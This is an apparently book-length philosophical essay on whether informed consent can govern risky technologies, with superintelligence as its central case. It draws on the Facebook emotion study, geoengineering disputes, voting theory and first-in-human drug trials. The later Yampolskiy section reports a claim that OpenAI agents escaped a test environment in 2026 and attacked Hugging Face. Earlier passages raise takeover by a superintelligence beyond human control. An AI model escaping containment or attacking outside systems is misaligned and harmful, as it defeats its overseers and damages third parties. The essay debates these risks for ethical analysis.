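Consent is far easier to request on the internet, and companies request it constantly. Under notice and consent, a company publishes what it will do with people's data and treats a click or continued use as agreement. In 2008, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an American would need about 200 hours a year to read every privacy policy she came across. Few people read them all. When Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked students to join an invented social network, 98% missed a clause in the terms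 that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment.

The European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, sets a higher standard for consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and as easy to withdraw as to give. Companies can often avoid this standard by relying on another legal ground, such as their own legitimate interests.

The best-known dispute about online consent concerns an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For one week in January 2012, the company withheld some posts with positive words from some users' news feeds and some posts with negative words from others'. People who saw fewer positive posts went on to use slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. When Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in June 2014, they wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's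 data use policy. Journalists then discovered that Facebook had added research to the policy's list of data uses four months after the experiment. The journal's editor published a statement of concern, which acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research.

The effect was tiny, and probably few users were seriously harmed. But the usual excuses for not asking for consent didn't apply. Facebook knew who the subjects were, could have reached them all within minutes, and could have left out anyone who refused without spoiling the study. Its users had agreed to use a social network, but, as with the chatbot user in the previous section, that agreement didn't cover everything else the company might do.

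### Geoengineering

Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate to counter global warming. The most disputed kind would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to slightly reduce the sunlight reaching the ground. This might cool the planet cheaply, but it could also change rainfall that millions of people depend on, and nobody could avoid its effects.

In 2009, a group of British academics sent Parliament five principles for governing geoengineering research, which became known as the Oxford Principles. Under the second, researchers should, wherever possible, "notify, consult, and ideally obtain the prior informed consent of" those affected. Capturing carbon dioxide within one country would probably need only national or local agreement, whereas releasing particles into the stratosphere would probably need global agreement. Rayner and colleagues, who wrote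 or helped to explain the principles, deliberately leave open whether any group may veto an experiment. They also leave open whether someone whose moral or cultural beliefs are offended counts as affected. Where local custom allows, they would accept consent inferred from what people buy. A researcher could therefore follow the second principle without getting anyone's consent.

An early dispute concerned SPICE, a British project that planned to field-test equipment for delivering such particles. Rayner and colleagues report that a staged review delayed the test to allow wider consultation, though it was eventually cancelled for other reasons. Lack of consultation was central to a later dispute in Sweden. Researchers at Harvard University had planned an experiment called SCoPEx, which would release a small amount of particles from a balloon into the stratosphere and study them with instruments.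 According to the Saami Council's *Petition to shut down the SCoPEx project*, the team turned to northern Sweden after several plans to fly over the United States failed. It scheduled a first flight for June 2021 near Kiruna, in the homeland of the Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and the Kola peninsula. The Sámi heard about it from an environmental network, according to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), an analysis of the dispute.

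This first flight would only have tested equipment. According to *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*, the researchers had intended to invite public comment once the flights that released particles began. The Saami Council, which represents Sámi organisations in several countries, did not want to wait. In its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, written with Swedish environmental groups, it complained that nobody had consulted the Sámi or Swedish society at large, and warned that the technology itself risked catastrophe. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called off the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

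The project's advisory committee responded to the cancellation by promising to listen to Swedish and Indigenous views. By then the Council was demanding that the project end everywhere, and more than thirty Indigenous organisations had signed its letter to Harvard. An equipment test would have exposed the Sámi to hardly any physical danger, so under a strictly medical standard of consent they would have had little to refuse. They objected to their land being used to advance a technology they rejected. *Dimming the midnight sun?* gives a practical reason for objecting so early. Indigenous peoples have learned that developers rarely give up a project once they have spent heavily on it.

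Communities consulted earlier sometimes consent. Australian researchers asked the local Indigenous organisation before testing a way of brightening clouds over the Great Barrier Reef. The organisation consented and sent an observer. In Haida Gwaii, off the coast of western Canada, a company fertilised the ocean with the approval of one of the islands' two Haida band councils. Many Haida rejected the experiment and said the council's approval did not reflect the majority's opinion. Both teams could claim Indigenous consent, but only the Australian team had it from a body that the community generally accepted as its representative.

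### Three kinds of consent to geoengineering

The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong argues in *Consenting to Geoengineering* that people who demand consent to geoengineering usually assume, without argument, that it must be explicit. He considers two alternatives to explicit consent and finds serious problems with all three kinds of consent.

Explicit consent has the clearest authority, because people actually endorse the decision. But researchers could not collect it from everyone on Earth, could not expect everyone to agree, and cannot ask future generations. It is also unclear how consent can be informed when the science is deeply uncertain, or voluntary when people cannot opt out.

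Wong uses "implied consent" to mean agreement inferred from choices people have made in similar situations, rather than from their silence in a meeting. The argument is that people who accept the dangers of one technology have implicitly accepted another that is equally dangerous. Wong objects that this requires an objective scale of risk, which is of little use when the probabilities are unknown. It also assumes that the values people apply as shoppers carry over to politics and never change. Experts using this scale could then declare, without speaking to anyone, that the public had consented.

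Hypothetical consent is the easiest kind to apply because no one has to be asked, which also makes its authority doubtful. Wong notes that if a decision is legitimate because it reflects values that reasonable people would accept, one could appeal to those values directly and leave consent out. People with different ideas of a good life may also disagree even on the conditions under which to imagine the choice.

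Wong's more original claim is that the kind of consent people prefer depends on their politics. Someone who thinks legitimate decisions come from citizens deliberating together will look for explicit consent, while someone who prefers elected representatives to decide may think it enough that people would accept the institution. So he describes two ways to build consent into governance. A theory-driven approach defends an ideal political order and derives the right kind of consent from it. This gives a clear reason for the choice, but people across the world are unlikely to agree on the ideal. A contextual approach starts from the technology and the political beliefs of the people whose consent is needed. It could require free, prior and informed consent under a people's own customary law in one place, and something less direct elsewhere.

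The contextual approach fits the cases better, since a project that affects a village needs a different procedure from one that affects the planet. Wong suggests that putting particles in the stratosphere may call for a model other than explicit consent, partly because it would affect so many people. He does not dwell on the danger of taking this as a general rule, which is that the more people a developer endangered, the weaker the test he would face. Asking more people is harder, but that is a poor reason to demand less of a project.

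### From consent to legitimacy

In 2009, David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer proposed three principles for large experiments in reflecting sunlight, modelled on the rules for research with human subjects. Researchers should obtain the global public's consent, protect people's basic rights while sharing risks and benefits justly, and make each experiment no longer or larger than necessary. Wong describes the first principle as a requirement of informed consent, meant to respect participants' autonomy.

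By 2013, Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer had come to think that the medical model of consent failed in an important respect. In *Political Legitimacy in Decisions about Experiments in Solar Radiation Management*, they explain that one person can join an antidepressant trial while another stays out, and neither choice puts the other at risk. In a large climate experiment, nobody can take part unless everyone does, so if every participant had to consent, no such experiment could ever be ethical. But societies rarely demand unanimity for collective decisions. Democratic governments change tax rates and fluoridate drinking water although many citizens object. They conclude that legitimacy plays the role in these collective decisions that consent plays in individual ones.

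The change was smaller than it sounds, because even in 2009 Morrow and colleagues had suggested that consent voiced through national representatives might be enough. They later added an account of the institution that would have to decide, borrowing a standard from the political philosophers Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane. Under that standard, a global institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states, given by their governments. It must also respect human rights, keep to its stated mission, do more good than any feasible alternative, and be open enough for outsiders to challenge and punish it. Morrow and colleagues would add the consent of at least the larger undemocratic states, since much of the world's population lives in them.

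*Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* (Horton, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) also rejects the claim that reflecting sunlight is inherently undemocratic. A related C2G article, *Can solar geoengineering be democratically governed?*, responds to the objection that nobody could opt out by arguing that no process for making binding political decisions can include a right to opt out.

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks every collective decision needs unanimous consent. It doesn't settle whether a majority may impose a grave danger on the rest, and fluoridating water is much milder than an experiment that could disrupt the rains. Morrow and colleagues limit their proposal to research, and say that deploying the technology might require stricter conditions. Their argument also doesn't justify researchers acting before a suitable institution exists, so a company can't rely on it just by saying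 that asking everyone is impossible.

In 2024, the American Geophysical Union proposed a framework for climate research under which funders would require an independent body to approve any project with significant risks before it begins. Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research* (2024) suggests that universities treat this as a precedent for other high-risk technologies.

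### Van de Poel's conditions

Van de Poel agrees that informed consent is the wrong test for most new technologies, but he wants to keep the moral concern behind it. He proposes sixteen conditions for introducing a technology that society has little experience with. Seven concern harm and require developers to learn what they can by other means first, then proceed gradually, monitor the results, contain the risks and remain able to stop. Developers should also avoid locking society in to the technology or weakening its capacity to cope with surprises. Two more require a reasonable expectation of social benefit and a clear division of responsibility.

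Van de Poel replaces informed consent with four conditions. The people exposed to the experiment must be informed, they must be able to influence how it is set up, run and stopped, and they must be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimised body must also approve the experiment. Van de Poel calls this approval a form of collective consent, but he recognises that a majority might use it to sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit. The rights to influence and withdraw are meant to prevent this, together with three final conditions on protecting the vulnerable, sharing risks fairly and reversing or compensating harm.

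The right to withdraw is the weak point. Van de Poel rejects individual consent partly because some risks are collective, but people cannot withdraw from a collective risk any more easily than they can refuse it. Someone who dislikes a sunscreen can stop using it, but a family living beside a chemical plant would have to move house, and nobody can move away from a risk created in the stratosphere. So dissenters lack this protection where the majority has the most power over them. Compensation also fails if a harm leaves nobody to compensate.

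He would reply that each condition is an obligation that stronger moral reasons can override, and he expects people to revise the list with experience. The list is therefore more useful for debating a technology than for authorising it. AI companies can fairly say that they meet a few of the conditions in part, since they release models one at a time and have sometimes paused training after incidents. But they can't offer anyone a way to withdraw from the risk that a later system escapes human control.

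### Where a refusal counted

Consent worked best where the exposed group was clearly defined and could stop the project by refusing. Eurajoki and the Indigenous organisation at the Great Barrier Reef could both have refused, which made their agreement meaningful. In Nevada, the group was also clearly defined, but Congress could override the state's veto. Nevada never agreed, and the repository was not built. Facebook did not ask its users for consent, though they could easily have refused if asked.

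The Sámi case fits this pattern only loosely. Solar geoengineering might eventually affect everyone on Earth, and the Saami Council could not speak for them all. Its objection succeeded because the balloon needed a launch site. Developers of advanced AI also need sites for their data centres, and a town that refuses one may keep it out. But a developer, like Oxitec, can look for another town, and if the system built there escapes human control, the first town's refusal will not have made it any safer.

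## Whose consent would be needed, and could each person have a veto?

A town that refuses a data centre represents only its own residents, but a superintelligence that escaped human control could kill people on every continent. Many political theorists would argue that all of those people should have had a say. They usually appeal to the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it.

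Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the principle to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, a collection of Roman law, that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl revived it as a rule for governments, but immediately saw that it might include too many people. A friend of his in Latin America had suggested, half seriously, that people in his country should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

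Fung and Gray illustrate the principle with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions benefit and others suffer worse storms. Foreign governments have no vote in Texas, so they send spies, and one sends soldiers. An AI company is in a similar position, since it works from a few private sites but the danger reaches everyone. Dahl wrote only about governments, but many of the theorists Fung and Gray discuss apply the principle to companies too.

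Having a say, however, is less than having a veto. A say might be a vote, a right to speak at a hearing, or only a requirement that decision-makers consider how they will affect people. A patient has a veto over surgery, because the surgeon must stop if the patient says no. Someone could accept the all-affected principle and still deny that each affected person should have a veto.

### Who counts as affected?

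Suppose a city can afford either a bridge in the north or a clinic in the south. If only those whom the decision actually affects may vote, then only northerners should have voted if the bridge wins, and only southerners if the clinic wins, so nobody can know who should vote until the vote is over. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Goodin argued from this problem that a decision should include everyone whom any of the options might affect. That is nearly everybody, since money spent on one thing could always have gone to another. He concluded that, in principle, justice to affected interests means giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admitted that this was impractical and proposed looking for the nearest workable arrangement.

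Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but thinks it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of deciding who belongs in which electorate. If a worldwide vote is impractical, it doesn't follow that a nation should vote rather than a village, since a national vote may be impractical for the same reasons. Lagerspetz also worries that if a million unaffected people vote on a decision that affects a thousand, the thousand no longer control their own lives. Goodin replies that people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. But real voters often act on prejudice or on a wish to interfere in their neighbours' lives.

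These problems matter for a data centre's water supply, where people far away have little at stake. They matter much less for superintelligence, because extinction would kill everyone, so a principle that covers serious dangers already includes everyone. Goodin's wider reading adds people who could be harmed by delay, such as a patient who might die waiting for a cure that faster AI research would have found. She has a claim to be heard before a government orders a pause. But developers don't need her permission to refrain from building a machine, even though they may need everyone's permission to build a dangerous one.

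A rival view, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to those who must obey a decision. Olympe de Gouges, an early feminist, appealed to it during the French Revolution when she argued that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. On this view, a woman who breathes smoke from a power station across the border has no claim to vote on it, because the laws that license it don't bind her. An AI company makes no laws, so Americans could claim a say only in how their government regulates it, and someone in Kenya could not claim even that, although an accident with its AI might kill her too.

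Goodin thinks that even this principle now reaches across borders. In a chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), he notes that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners for terrorism, or for counterfeiting their currency, wherever it happens. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) argue that the best version of the principle still has serious difficulties and needs the all-affected principle to supplement it. One such difficulty would arise if a company or a state used superintelligence to rule over people, because they would gain their claim to a say only after the decision that mattered most to them.

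### Hansson's objections

Informed consent may still be the wrong way to give all these people a say. In 2006, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that attempts to transfer informed consent from medicine to engineering, land use and business had failed wherever they dealt with people as a group. He thought it might suit a company's relations with individual customers and employees.

One of his objections is that nobody can identify the affected group precisely enough. Unlike a surgeon, the planners of a chemical plant can't say exactly whom they are putting at risk, because they don't know exactly how far the danger extends. Extinction is an exception, because it would affect everyone. The objection still applies to milder outcomes, since no company could list in advance the people whose jobs its systems will eliminate.

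Hansson also thought it unrealistic to give every affected person the veto that informed consent implies, an objection that van de Poel later took up. In medicine, one patient with no expertise can overrule any number of expert physicians, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but her veto usually covers only her own treatment.

He put most weight on a third objection, that informed consent asks people to accept or reject a finished proposal when they should have helped to shape it. Asveld cites hospital research that found patients often had little choice beyond taking or refusing the treatment offered, and that many didn't mind. But people who dispute a technology's purpose, as the opponents of the phone masts did, want a say before the product exists.

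Suppose a pollster asks a woman whether she consents to superintelligence. She might accept a slower project, medical tools that could never run a government, or the same system under public control. Her answer would either rule out all of these or permit whatever the companies had already planned, so everyone on Earth might say yes and still have preferred something else.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

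How unrealistic is a universal veto? Suppose that each of 8 billion people would refuse a project with a probability of one in a billion, independently of everyone else. The chance that they all agree is

(1 − 10<sup>−9</sup>)<sup>8,000,000,000</sup> ≈ e<sup>−8</sup> ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. On average, eight people would refuse, and one is enough. Even a 50% chance of unanimity would require each person's probability of refusing to be no more than about one in 11.5 billion.

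People read the same news and persuade each other, so at any given average rate of refusal, unanimity is more likely than if they decided independently. But a refusal rate of one in a billion is unrealistically low. If each person independently had a one in a hundred chance of refusing, even a village of 300 would agree unanimously only about 5% of the time. Most voters in Key Haven opposed the modified mosquitoes, where the stakes were far lower than with transformative AI.

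A universal veto over superintelligence would therefore amount to a ban, but people might still have a right to that veto. A chemist who wanted to test a poison in the world's water supply would also fail to get everybody's permission, and we should conclude that he must not run the test. The case for overriding refusals is much stronger when doing nothing would be deadly. If an asteroid were heading for Earth and the only way to deflect it carried a small risk, letting one person forbid the attempt would fail to respect everyone else.

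### Hold-outs and the cost of being outvoted

The calculation assumes that people refuse only because they dislike the project, but under unanimity some would refuse in order to be paid. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock observe in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962, chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions") that each voter has a monopoly over his own consent, which the others need, and can try to get the entire benefit of the agreement in return for it. The most stubborn would gain the most, and a large group would probably never agree. If eight billion people held a veto over a lucrative AI project, each could demand all of its profits.

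A rule slightly weaker than unanimity makes agreement far easier. Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, describes towns where 20% of the property owners in an area can block an exception to the zoning rules, so anyone who wants an exception needs at least 80% to agree, openly or by staying silent. An owner who demands a fortune gains nothing, because the person seeking the exception can get a neighbour's agreement instead.

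Anyone choosing a voting rule therefore has to weigh two costs. As a decision requires more votes, it becomes less likely to go against her, and under unanimity the cost she expects from being outvoted falls to zero. But reaching a decision takes more time and bargaining, and this cost rises steeply as the rule approaches unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock's rational voter chooses the rule with the lowest total. Some invented figures for a group of 100 people show how this works:

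| Votes required | Expected cost of being outvoted | Cost of deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| 80 | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| 100 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

With these figures, she would choose the 80-vote rule. If being outvoted harmed her a hundred times as much, the totals would be 4,005, 1,512 and 90, and she would insist on unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock likewise conclude that a person who faces severe damage will accept only a rule that works much like unanimity.

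Transformative AI makes both costs enormous. Being outvoted could mean death, which favours a veto, but bargaining among eight billion people might never end. The model therefore doesn't settle whether each person should have a veto, but it does suggest what is wrong with the present arrangement. For someone who fears other people's decisions, the worst rule Buchanan and Tullock consider is one that lets any single member act for the whole group. Something close to that rule applies when any company with enough money and computers can expose everyone to the same danger.

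*The Rule of Unanimity* argues that the only rational reason to accept less than unanimity is the time and effort that deciding takes. A person can agree in advance to majority rule because she expects a long series of votes, in which her gains from winning some will make up for her losses on others. She can therefore accept losing a vote on a swimming pool, but if a vote on superintelligence gets her killed, she won't be alive to gain from later votes.

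They also use compensation to test whether a project is worthwhile. If stopping a factory's smoke is worth more to the neighbours than it costs the owner, the neighbours should be able to pay him enough to agree, ignoring the cost of negotiating. A translator might similarly accept a pension in return for losing her work to AI. But some people would not accept a risk to their children's lives for any sum.

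Idris, the fisherman who has never used a chatbot, may want nothing from an AI company except that it not endanger him. He isn't a hold-out in the economists' sense, because he isn't refusing in order to get a better deal. A rule designed to defeat extortion would still override his refusal, and an exception for people like him would be hard to write because an extortionist can also claim to be frightened.

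### Can a group consent for its members?

Perhaps a group can consent even if some members refuse. *Group consent* (2018), a chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of the Ethics of Consent*, considers corporate, collective and participatory interpretations of this idea. To test them, suppose that humanity somehow approves a project to build superintelligence, and that Idris votes against it because he doesn't want to risk his life.

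Corporate consent comes from a group as an entity, which may have a moral standing of its own. A people might give it by letting a company use land that belongs to all of them. Lupin and Townsend explain in *Indigenous collective Rights to Consultation and representative Speech* that the United Nations declaration on Indigenous peoples gives such communities a collective right to a say, which they exercise through their own representative institutions. Humanity has no institution that could plausibly speak for it. Even if it had one, humanity could waive only its own rights, and Idris's life does not belong to humanity.

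The chapter uses "collective consent" in a narrower sense than the one used so far, focusing on the role a group plays for its individual members. A trade union's strike vote, for example, may bind a reluctant member partly because she benefits from belonging to a union that acts together. That benefit could justify costing her a week's pay, but it would hardly justify enrolling her in a drug trial. Idris also benefits from living among people who make some decisions together, and he may owe them taxes for it, but it is much less clear that he owes it to them to accept a risk to his life.

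Participatory consent requires involving the affected people at various stages, which partly answers Hansson's complaint about ready-made proposals. If Idris helped choose the safety tests and won a slower timetable, the organisers have shown him more respect than if they had only sent him a ballot paper. But if they then go ahead against his vote, they still don't have his consent.

The philosopher Jukka Varelius defended collective informed consent in 2009 against the objection that consent always means a veto. He thinks vetoes have some uses in groups, and that where they are inappropriate, each person's power over the decision should depend on her stake in it. For example, he finds it implausible that someone could veto the use of land she owns but cares nothing about, if other people could survive only by using it. He also suggests that a decision procedure can be criticised if it infringes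 people's interests without compensating them.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend a similar rule for elections because they think people should be able to shape their own lives. If a decision affects one of three voters more than it affects the other two combined, she gets more than half of the voting weight and can veto it. They argue that this would not simply hand power to the rich, because having a lot of money at stake need not mean having a strong interest. A billionaire's stake in an AI company could count for less than a poor community's stake in its way of life.

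Weighted votes would help a family living beside a chemical plant, who bear far more of the danger than anyone else, but they would barely help Idris. Superintelligence threatens everyone else's life too, so his share of the vote would still be tiny. He gets better protection from Angell and Huseby's further claim that people's equal moral worth forbids sacrificing some people's vital interests to benefit others, except in extreme cases.

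Supporters of the project could reply that they aren't sacrificing Idris, because they run the same risk and he will share in the cures and the wealth if it succeeds. That makes his complaint weaker than that of a villager whose neighbours dump their waste on her land. But each supporter has accepted the gamble only for himself. If they go ahead, they owe it to Idris at least to keep the risk no larger than the purpose requires and to give him a fair share of the gains. They also still need a justification that doesn't depend on his having agreed.

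### Those who cannot answer

More than two billion people alive today are children, and the youngest can neither give nor refuse consent, so a rule that literally required everyone's consent could not be met.

Parents usually consent on their children's behalf. A mother can agree to an operation her baby needs, but she is supposed to choose what is good for the baby. Research rules commonly limit the risks she may accept on the baby's behalf for other people's benefit. She might be able to consent to a gamble on AI if the baby had a fatal disease that nothing else could cure in time. If the baby were healthy, it is doubtful that she could accept a serious risk of its death in return for a richer world. Parents may also have different interests from their children. A father of sixty with a failing heart has more to gain from fast medical progress, and fewer years to lose, than his five-year-old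 daughter.

Presuming that a baby would agree is no better, because she has no settled values that we could use to predict her answer. A fifteen-year-old often has such values, but if he understands what the companies are attempting and objects, an adult who presumes his consent is ignoring his objection.

Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that approval after the event is not consent, even if children grow up to be grateful for what was done. If a thief takes a bicycle and the owner later tells him to keep it, the thief still stole it, and the owner's approval is closer to forgiveness. The right to refuse protects people only if others need their permission before acting.

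Gunderson, writing about heritable genetic changes, thinks it makes no sense to say that people who don't yet exist either consent or fail to consent. Nor can anyone decide for them as a relative decides for a patient in a coma, because the relative relies on what the patient used to value, and nobody knows what people several generations from now will value. Some philosophers would presume future people's consent to things that are useful whatever a person wants, such as greater intelligence. Gunderson answers that somebody could always have reasons to reject such things, citing Jürgen Habermas's observation that a good memory can be a curse for a person with things to forget.

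Politics has the same difficulty. A parliament could appoint someone to speak for the unborn, and might make better decisions as a result, but Lagerspetz points out that the unborn would not have authorised their representative and so would not be taking part. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, argues that nobody alive today can affect people who live several generations later, so the all-affected principle need not include them. This is hard to believe about buried nuclear waste or an AI system that governs for centuries, because today's choices can determine how future people live even if they also change which people are born.

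Developers may not treat future people badly just because they can't ask for their consent. Gunderson's argument also implies that this lack of consent is no objection to helping them. He says it would be absurd to let a child be born with Tay-Sachs, a devastating genetic disease, just because she couldn't agree to its prevention. He thinks a proxy for people who have never been able to decide can only act in what seems to be their best interest. He would also judge genetic changes by whether they preserve people's capacity to reason about right and wrong and to act on that reasoning. By that standard, an AI transition that left later generations comfortable but unable to make moral choices would be a serious wrong. If humanity died out instead, there would be no later generations to wrong, so their lack of consent couldn't be what makes losing them bad.

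AI systems might also count among the affected if they have interests, but it is disputed whether any do and how anyone could tell. Unlike a newborn, a chatbot can answer when someone asks for its consent. But the company that trained it may have trained it to say yes, and in that case the company would learn nothing from its agreement.

An AI system's developer would make a poor proxy for its consent because the developer profits from the answer. An independent guardian would avoid that conflict of interest but might not know what is good for the system, for instance whether switching it off harms it. Presumed consent works for an unconscious patient because most people want to live, but nobody can safely assume that software does. An unexpected refusal might be better evidence of a system's interests than agreement that its developer had trained into it, though it could also result from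 a fault in the training. Giving every system a vote would make matters worse, because a company could copy one model a million times overnight, and the copies would probably all vote the way it had trained them to.

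## Can people consent to risks nobody can describe?

A veto over superintelligence is of limited use to people who can't find out what they would be accepting. A surgeon can describe an operation before the patient agrees to it, but nobody, including AI companies, can describe in any detail what a machine far cleverer than its makers would do.

Sometimes people don't know what will happen but do know the odds. A healthy patient has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from a general anaesthetic. An anaesthetist who tells her this and mentions what else might go wrong has told her most of what she needs to know to consent. The passenger in Häggström's taxi also knows the odds.

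With extinction by AI, people know what the outcome would be, but experts disagree widely about how likely it is. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, gives a probability of around 2% that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction. Häggström reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25% in 2023. The host of the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) reminded Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, that he had put the odds of extinction above 99%.

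An honest disclosure would have to give the range of these estimates, explain why people disagree, and say who stands to profit if the public believes the lower figures. It could not reduce the estimates to one number, since none of the three men believes their average of about 40%. Disputed odds don't make consent impossible. A patient whose doctors disagree about an operation can listen to both and choose, but a doctor who tells her only the more optimistic opinion has misled her.

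In other cases nobody has thought of the outcome. Families who bought refrigerators in the 1930s had reason to welcome chlorofluorocarbons, a new group of coolants, because several of the older gases were poisonous and sometimes leaked. Nobody knew that the new gases could destroy the ozone layer until two chemists worked it out in 1974, so even the most honest salesman in 1935 could not have warned his customers. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), summarising an article by Yampolskiy, makes a similar point about people in the tenth century, who could not have known what people in the twenty-first would be able to do.

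People seeking consent can't list dangers that nobody has imagined, but they can say that the list is incomplete, how far the damage might spread, and who could stop the project if something unexpected happened. The refrigerator salesman could have said that the coolant gas was new, that it would eventually escape into the air, and that nobody knew what it would do there. Most customers would still have bought the refrigerator, but they would have known more about what they were accepting.

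### Agreeing to a description

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks informed consent justifies less than people suppose, even when nobody is hiding anything. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), she argues that people always consent to an action under some description, and that their consent doesn't automatically carry over to other descriptions of the same action or to its consequences. A woman may agree to a genetic test, but if nobody has explained what a positive result would mean, she hasn't agreed to receive the bad news.

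A person can consent to something under one description without consenting to it under another. Oedipus agreed to marry the queen of Thebes without knowing that she was his mother, so he didn't agree to marry his mother.

In 1990, researchers from Arizona State University began taking blood from members of the Havasupai, a tribe in the Grand Canyon with a high rate of diabetes. The consent form mentioned research into behavioural and medical disorders, but many donors understood that the blood was for studying diabetes. Scientists later used it to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration from Asia, which contradicted the Havasupai's account of their origins. In the dispute that followed, the university could point to the wording of the form, and the donors could point to the diabetes research they understood they had agreed to. In 2010, the university paid 41 members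 of the tribe $700,000 and returned the blood.

Taken literally, O'Neill's claim would invalidate too much consent. If a woman lends her neighbour her car, and neither of them knows it is the oldest Volvo in the county, he does nothing wrong by driving it. Her permission covers the car under a description she never considered, because the difference wouldn't matter to her. A plan to use the car in a bank robbery would matter. A more workable test is whether the person had good reason to care about what the description left out, and the Havasupai donors plainly did.

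By that test, consent to "building superintelligence" would cover very little. Someone could describe the same project as building a machine that cures cancer or one that nobody can switch off, and both descriptions might turn out to be true. A woman whose husband has cancer might welcome the cure and still refuse a machine that nobody can switch off. If a company asked her only about the cure, it would not have her consent to build such a machine.

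The neutral definition of superintelligence isn't much better, because it specifies that the machine could outdo humans but leaves open what it will do and who, if anyone, will direct it. Most people would want to know this before agreeing. A company can accurately describe the training run, the data centre and the safety tests, but someone who agrees to those has agreed only to an engineering project, when her main concern is what happens after it succeeds.

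### Yampolskiy's argument

Yampolskiy thinks better descriptions can't solve the problem. On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in 2025, he argued that AI companies are experimenting on humans, that such experiments require consent, and that people can't consent to something they don't understand. He concluded that nobody could ever run the experiment ethically, because nobody can explain or predict these systems.

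Yampolskiy's reasons are technical. On The Great Simplification, he contrasts a program that schedules flights with a system that does original physics. A tester can check that the program never books a departure after the passenger is due to arrive, but nobody can write a check like that for discoveries that haven't been made. Looking inside the system is of limited help, because it is an enormous table of numbers. A researcher might find that one of them responds to faces and still not know how the whole system reaches a decision. In an essay in the magazine *Nautilus*, Yampolskiy and a co-author argue that to control a superintelligence, people would have to explain its choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. They conclude that this problem has no solution if the AI can improve itself.

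The claim that consent requires this kind of understanding is weak. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered, in 1971, how it relieves pain, but this didn't weaken their patients' consent. The patients knew roughly what aspirin does to people, which was enough. Similarly, a beginner playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves, but he knows that he will lose and that the program won't injure him. He can consent to the game because he knows the worst that can happen.

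Some of Yampolskiy's own claims imply that AI risks can be partly predicted. A post on Mind Matters (2019), based on his paper *Unpredictability of AI*, concludes that completely safe AI is impossible but that people can still aim for safer AI, because they can make some predictions about the systems they design. On The Great Simplification, he says that a prediction he published in 2012 was confirmed in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. If he could foresee such an escape, the public can know at least some of the risks it would be accepting.

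His pessimism even makes disclosure simpler. He compares a safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and says his 99% figure just reflects his view that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. Someone who believed him could tell the public that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence and that it will almost certainly kill them. A person who heard this and still agreed would have understood the main point, just as someone can understand the danger of jumping off a cliff without knowing which bone will break first. So his premises support the claim that hardly anyone would consent more strongly than the claim that nobody could.

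The argument is stronger for people who think the outcome might be good and want to know how bad it could get. Yampolskiy thinks it could be worse than extinction, since a superintelligence might keep people alive and make them suffer, perhaps out of scientific curiosity about pain. If nobody can rule this out, an informed person can agree only to give the machine complete power over her. An adult can perhaps agree to that for herself, but doctors don't ask patients for consent that broad.

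### The first people to take a drug

Doctors sometimes ask volunteers to take drugs that no one has taken before. In March 2006, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy men received an experimental antibody called TGN1412. The dose was one five-hundredth of the amount that had seemed safe in monkeys. Within a day, all six were critically ill with failing organs, a reaction unlike anything the researchers had expected. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

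Volunteers for such trials can still give valid consent if the researchers tell them the drug is new and may harm them in ways nobody has foreseen. They accept a danger that was described to them as unknown, so O'Neill's point about descriptions doesn't invalidate their consent.

But a signature is only part of what makes these trials acceptable. The Petrie-Flom Center (2023), which studies health law at Harvard, explains that American rules protect participants in federally regulated research more strongly than the common law protects patients, because researchers aim to obtain information rather than do what is best for the participant. Participants cannot waive that protection. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* argues that generative AI constantly involves experiments on people without comparable institutional checks. Volunteers need to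 understand somewhat less about the risks if an ethics committee has already rejected the most dangerous proposals, but an AI company's customers have no such committee.

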